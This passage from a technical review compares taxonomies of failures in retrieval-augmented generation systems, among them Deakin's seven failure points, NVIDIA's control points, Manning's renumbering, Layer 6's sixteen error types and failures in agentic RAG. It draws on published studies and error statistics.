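The AI Tutor pilot could have provided much better evidence for the paper's two main conclusions, because the team could have recorded which failures appeared only after release and whether its adjustments made them less common. But the team doesn't appear to have published the follow-up findings it promised.

AI Tutor is also missing from Deakin University's *Approved genAI tools for learning*, which lists four tools for students. One of them, Deakin GEM, is a general chatbot that the university has not trained on its units. The university tells students not to rely on it for facts about their courses. AI Tutor was meant to fill that gap. The university may have dropped AI Tutor, or it may still be running in a few units under another name.

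In its more recent work, the group accepts that much of the checking will happen after release and tries to make it easier. *TaskEval* (Widanapathiranage, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for teams that have neither labelled examples nor a suitable way of scoring their system. The researchers built it after working with a materials scientist who wanted to extract data from charts. In their example, GPT-5 left out some of a chart's values, got others wrong and added some that weren't there.

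A developer gives TaskEval a description of the task and a sample input. TaskEval suggests likely errors and ways to check for them, which the developer can accept or change. It then generates a checking program and a screen for human reviewers. For a chart, the screen shows the original beside a new chart drawn from the extracted numbers, so that a reviewer can spot differences. For a question about documents, it highlights the passages that support the answer, and the reviewer confirms or rejects them. The corrections become labelled examples, so the team gradually acquires the test data it lacked at the start. The checking program can run both during development and after release.

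TaskEval's developers have so far tested it only on a small scale. In 28 of 30 cases the redrawn chart matched the extracted numbers, though a chart would also have passed if those numbers were wrong. In 27 of 30 the answer came mainly from the passage with the most highlighting. These results suggest that the displays usually work, but they don't show whether reviewers catch more errors with them.

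## How practitioners and researchers have used the list

By May 2026, Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, had counted 95 citations of the seven failure points paper. The count probably misses many preprints, because Crossref relies on reference lists that publishers send it. It also doesn't distinguish papers that build on the seven failure points from those that cite them only to support the point that RAG systems are hard to build. *RAGVA* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025), for instance, deals with many of the same problems but cites the paper only twice, in passing.

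*Semantic Entanglement in Vector-Based Retrieval* (2026) makes more use of the failure points paper. It uses that paper's conclusion that developers can validate a RAG system only in operation as a reason to build continuous feedback into its own design. The feedback would be useful even if developers could do a good deal of testing before release.

### Versions for practitioners

Some practitioners repeat the list unchanged. Solita's blog post *Building robust language models with RAG one pitfall at a time* goes through the seven points and suggests ways to address them. Wenqi Glantz expanded them into twelve "pain points", all of which appear in modb.pro's Chinese translation of the article, *12个RAG痛点及其解决方案*. The five additions are loading data at scale, answering questions about structured data, extracting data from complex PDFs, having a fallback model, and security. Glantz prefers "pain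 point" to "failure point" because each one has a solution that developers can try before anything fails.

The longer list works as a checklist but is less useful for diagnosis. The original seven describe what went wrong with an answer, whereas the longer list also includes causes, such as a badly extracted PDF, which can lead to a missing answer. Glantz's remedies also don't always match the failures they are meant to fix. One remedy for missing content is to clean the data, for example by removing contradictions, but this can't supply an answer that no document contains. Barnett and colleagues associate contradictions with FP4.

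NVIDIA's engineers also started from the seven points. In *FACTS About Building Retrieval Augmented Generation-based Chatbots*, Akkiraju, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe three company chatbots and identify fifteen "control points", places where developers can adjust a RAG system. These run from loading the data to monitoring the finished product, and include query rewriting, which the Deakin list leaves out. The engineers found that answer quality depended most on chunking, query rewriting, reranking and the labels attached to documents, though they don't report how much each contributed.

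The NVIDIA engineers' most important addition is security. A company chatbot might correctly tell an employee something from a document that the employee has no permission to read, and none of the seven failure points covers this. NVIDIA chose a search product that respects document permissions and added filters for sensitive data. The team first put many of its safety rules in the prompt, but some models didn't follow them consistently, so the team moved the rules to separate checks before and after the model. The engineers also advise building source references from the records of the retrieved chunks instead of having the language model write them. The list doesn't cover correct answers with invented references either.

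Akkiraju and colleagues criticise both Barnett's team and Glantz for not discussing complex questions, testing, document security or flexible architectures. They are right about document permissions but wrong about testing, which is the subject of one of the Deakin paper's two main conclusions.

A book from the technical publisher Manning has changed the list itself. Its first chapter, Manning's *How RAG research prevents disasters*, presents seven failure points numbered FP1 to FP7. Six have nearly the same names as in the Deakin paper. The chapter drops "wrong format" and adds "factually inconsistent hallucination", in which the model contradicts the text it retrieved. As a result, three of the numbers have different meanings:

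| Number | Deakin paper | Manning chapter |
|---|---|---|
| FP3 | Not in context | Factually inconsistent hallucination |
| FP4 | Not extracted | Not in context |
| FP5 | Wrong format | Not extracted |

An engineer told to fix "FP4" might work on the prompt or on the stage that selects chunks for it, depending on which version the team had read. Using the failure points' names instead of their numbers would be safer.

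The new category separates two errors that the original list would presumably class together as FP4. In Manning's account, an Air Canada chatbot contradicted a policy it had retrieved and invented a discount. A bot could instead overlook the policy and say it couldn't find one. Inventing a discount can cost the company more, and a check for contradictions between the answer and its sources might catch it. The case for dropping "wrong format" is weaker, since a program that expects a table may not work if it receives a paragraph.

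### Longer lists and other kinds of failure

Yang and colleagues studied Transurban, a toll-road operator that replaced its menu-based customer assistant with a RAG system. Nine members of the engineering team took part in two focus group sessions of at least three hours each, from which the researchers identified eight challenges. Some resemble the Deakin failures. For example, the assistant's answers could be as short as "Pay toll online at link" or nearly as long as the whole support document, and both extremes would count as FP6.

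Other challenges fall outside the list. Customers may type card numbers into the chat, and an attacker could plant false toll prices where the system will retrieve them. Moving to a newer language model can also change how the assistant uses the retrieved text. A2I2 had studied a similar problem in image-labelling services. The study covers one company and doesn't count failures, so developers can use it to find more things to check, but not to decide which to check first.

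*Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, by Leung and colleagues at Layer 6 AI in Toronto, is a more direct rival. It lists 16 types of error: three in chunking, three in retrieval, two in reranking and eight in generation. They say that earlier lists, including Deakin's, came from "bare-bones pipelines" tested on simple datasets and so missed whole classes of error. This is fair about chunking and reranking, but less fair about the data, because two of the Deakin systems had real users asking their own questions.

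Leung and colleagues also say that the earlier work lacks specific examples and ways to reduce each error. Their paper is much better on both counts, although the Deakin team put examples in its public archive. However, their longer list doesn't fully cover Deakin's. It has no category for the wrong format, and it excludes faults in the corpus, so it counts missing content as an error only when the model should have declined to answer and didn't.

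In *Configuring RAG Systems*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead examined the causes of 654 problems with settings that people had reported in ten popular open-source RAG systems. About 73 per cent came from bugs in the code and 27 per cent from users' mistakes. The most common cause, at 28 per cent, was code that didn't work properly with an outside component such as a language model or database.

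Only 11 per cent of these problems showed up as poor answers, the subject of the Deakin list. Most of the others stopped the system or one of its stages from working. Poor answers may be more common than this figure suggests, because users are more likely to notice and report a crash. Even so, a team could deal with all seven failure points and still have a system that often fails to start.

In a third of the cases, the problem appeared at a different stage from its cause. One user of a note-taking program chose a mode called "Active Note", expecting the model to receive the whole note. The mode instead searched the note for relevant passages, so the model received too little text and gave a poor answer. An engineer using the Deakin list would probably call this FP2 and try to improve the search, although the user needed only a different setting or clearer documentation.

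Problems that appeared at least two stages away from their cause took a median of 161 hours to resolve, compared with 65 hours for the rest. Chen and colleagues chose this cutoff after trying five, and the times include waits for a maintainer to respond. Overall, distance and time were almost uncorrelated, so the finding supports checking earlier stages more than it supports predicting repair times.

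The best argument for the shorter list is that it is easy to use. For FP1 to FP4, an engineer can follow the right chunk through the system's records and see where it disappeared. Muthyam uses almost the same division, in which "retrieval", "packing" and "generation" failures correspond to FP2, FP3 and FP4. It takes more judgement to decide whether an answer shows "misinterpretation" or "contextual misalignment", two of the 16 types in the longer list.

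Leung and colleagues built an automatic classifier for their list and compared its labels with their own on 377 errors. The labels matched 57.8 per cent of the time for the stage and 40.3 per cent of the time for the type. The researchers had attributed 161 of the errors to retrieval, so labelling every error "retrieval" would have matched their stage labels 43 per cent of the time.

These figures measure how well a model applied the categories, and people might do better. The researchers who classified the configuration problems raised their agreement on detailed causes from 0.53 to 0.80, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This took several rounds of relabelling and discussion, which a small team may not have time for. Such a team could start with the seven failure points and add categories for security and false references if its product needs them.

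### Failures in newer systems

Language models have improved greatly since the Deakin team built its systems with GPT-4, but a better one can't do much about FP2 if a separate embedding model still does the searching. NVIDIA's engineers found that embedding search was poor at matching the names of people, places and companies, and got better results by combining it with keyword search.

Larger contexts help more directly, because the system can return more chunks and leave out fewer of them. Leung and colleagues tested something close to this with 3,108 questions in English, from fields including finance, law and medicine. Their system initially got 832 wrong, according to a model judge. They then divided the documents at sentence boundaries instead of at fixed lengths, returned more chunks from the search and passed more of them to the language model. The number of errors fell to 534:

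| Stage blamed for the error | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chunking | 239 | 88 |
| Retrieval | 262 | 130 |
| Reranking | 59 | 28 |
| Generation | 272 | 288 |

Errors attributed to retrieval and reranking, which roughly correspond to FP2 and FP3, fell by half. Generation errors rose slightly and became more than half of the total. Most were misinterpretations, which are close to FP4, such as mixing up two defendants' sentences. The unreliable automatic classifier assigned each error to a stage, and the team changed the chunking and the number of chunks at the same time, so the experiment can't show how much the larger context contributed.

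Missing content, FP1, looks almost solved in these results partly because of how the errors were classified. The classifier labelled only six of the original 832 errors as failures to decline. The system should have declined to answer in four of the examples that illustrate the 16 types, but only one of them appears under "abstention failure". The other three appear under oversized chunks, poor reranking and reliance on the model's own knowledge. Mohammadi's tests of prompts are better evidence that developers can reduce FP1.

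FP4 seems more likely to persist. Ahmed and colleagues found that even GPT-5.5 usually followed an outdated medical document over what it had learned in training. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) looks for an explanation using attribution graphs, which trace how parts of the input and steps inside the model contribute to an answer. The graphs showed models combining evidence over more steps, and in closer connection with the question, when they answered correctly. Retrieved text influenced wrong answers by a shallower route. This suggests that a model can have the right passage in its context and still process it too little to answer correctly.

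Developers with a small enough corpus can avoid FP2 and FP3 by giving the model every document. AI Tutor's 38 items might now fit, depending on how long the videos are. NVIDIA's largest chatbot searches about 500 million documents that take up more than 7 terabytes. A context of a million tokens holds roughly 4 megabytes of English text. Even if only 1 per cent of NVIDIA's data were text, it would fill that context more than 17,000 times, so the chatbot would still have to search and could miss the right document.

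The other major change is agentic RAG, in which a language model decides what to search for, reads the results and can search again. This means the system can sometimes recover from FP2. If a student asks about the word limit for Assignment 2 and the first search finds only forum threads, the model can search for "assignment guide" next. But if the first search returns last year's guide, the model may stop there because the guide appears to answer the question.

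*FAIR-RAG* (2025) describes a system that refines its searches repeatedly, and analyses 200 of its errors. Retrieval caused 32.5 per cent of them. In another 31 per cent, the model received the right evidence but gave a flawed answer. On a set of trivia questions about obscure facts, retrieval caused 47 per cent of errors. These are shares of the errors that remained, so they don't show how many the extra searches prevented, but they do show that FP2 and FP4 still occurred.

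*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) also attributes failures to both stages, 40.9 per cent to retrieval and 30.9 per cent to generation. It draws on more than 150 papers about very different systems, so these figures are a poor guide to what any one developer should expect.

Repeated searching also causes failures of its own. A further 12 per cent of the errors in *FAIR-RAG* came from the steps that process the question before the search. *Doctor-RAG* (2026), which aims to repair agentic systems, separates a "retriever error", where a sensible search fails to find the evidence, from a "search error", where faulty reasoning leads the model to search for the wrong thing. For example, a forum post might lead the model to believe wrongly that Assignment 2 is the group presentation. If it then searches for the presentation's word limit, finds the right chunk and reports it accurately, the student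 still gets the limit for a different assignment.

FP3 can also recur. Ten searches that each return five chunks produce up to 50 chunks, and a system that summarises or discards earlier results to make room may lose the one it needs. The model can also keep searching without getting closer to an answer, so Manning recommends a hard limit on the number of rounds.

An engineer investigating an agentic system needs a record of every search, including why the model ran it. *Doctor-RAG* assigns each failure to the earliest component whose mistake the system could not recover from without a repair. Under that rule, a search that misses the right document isn't treated as the source of the failure if a later search finds it.
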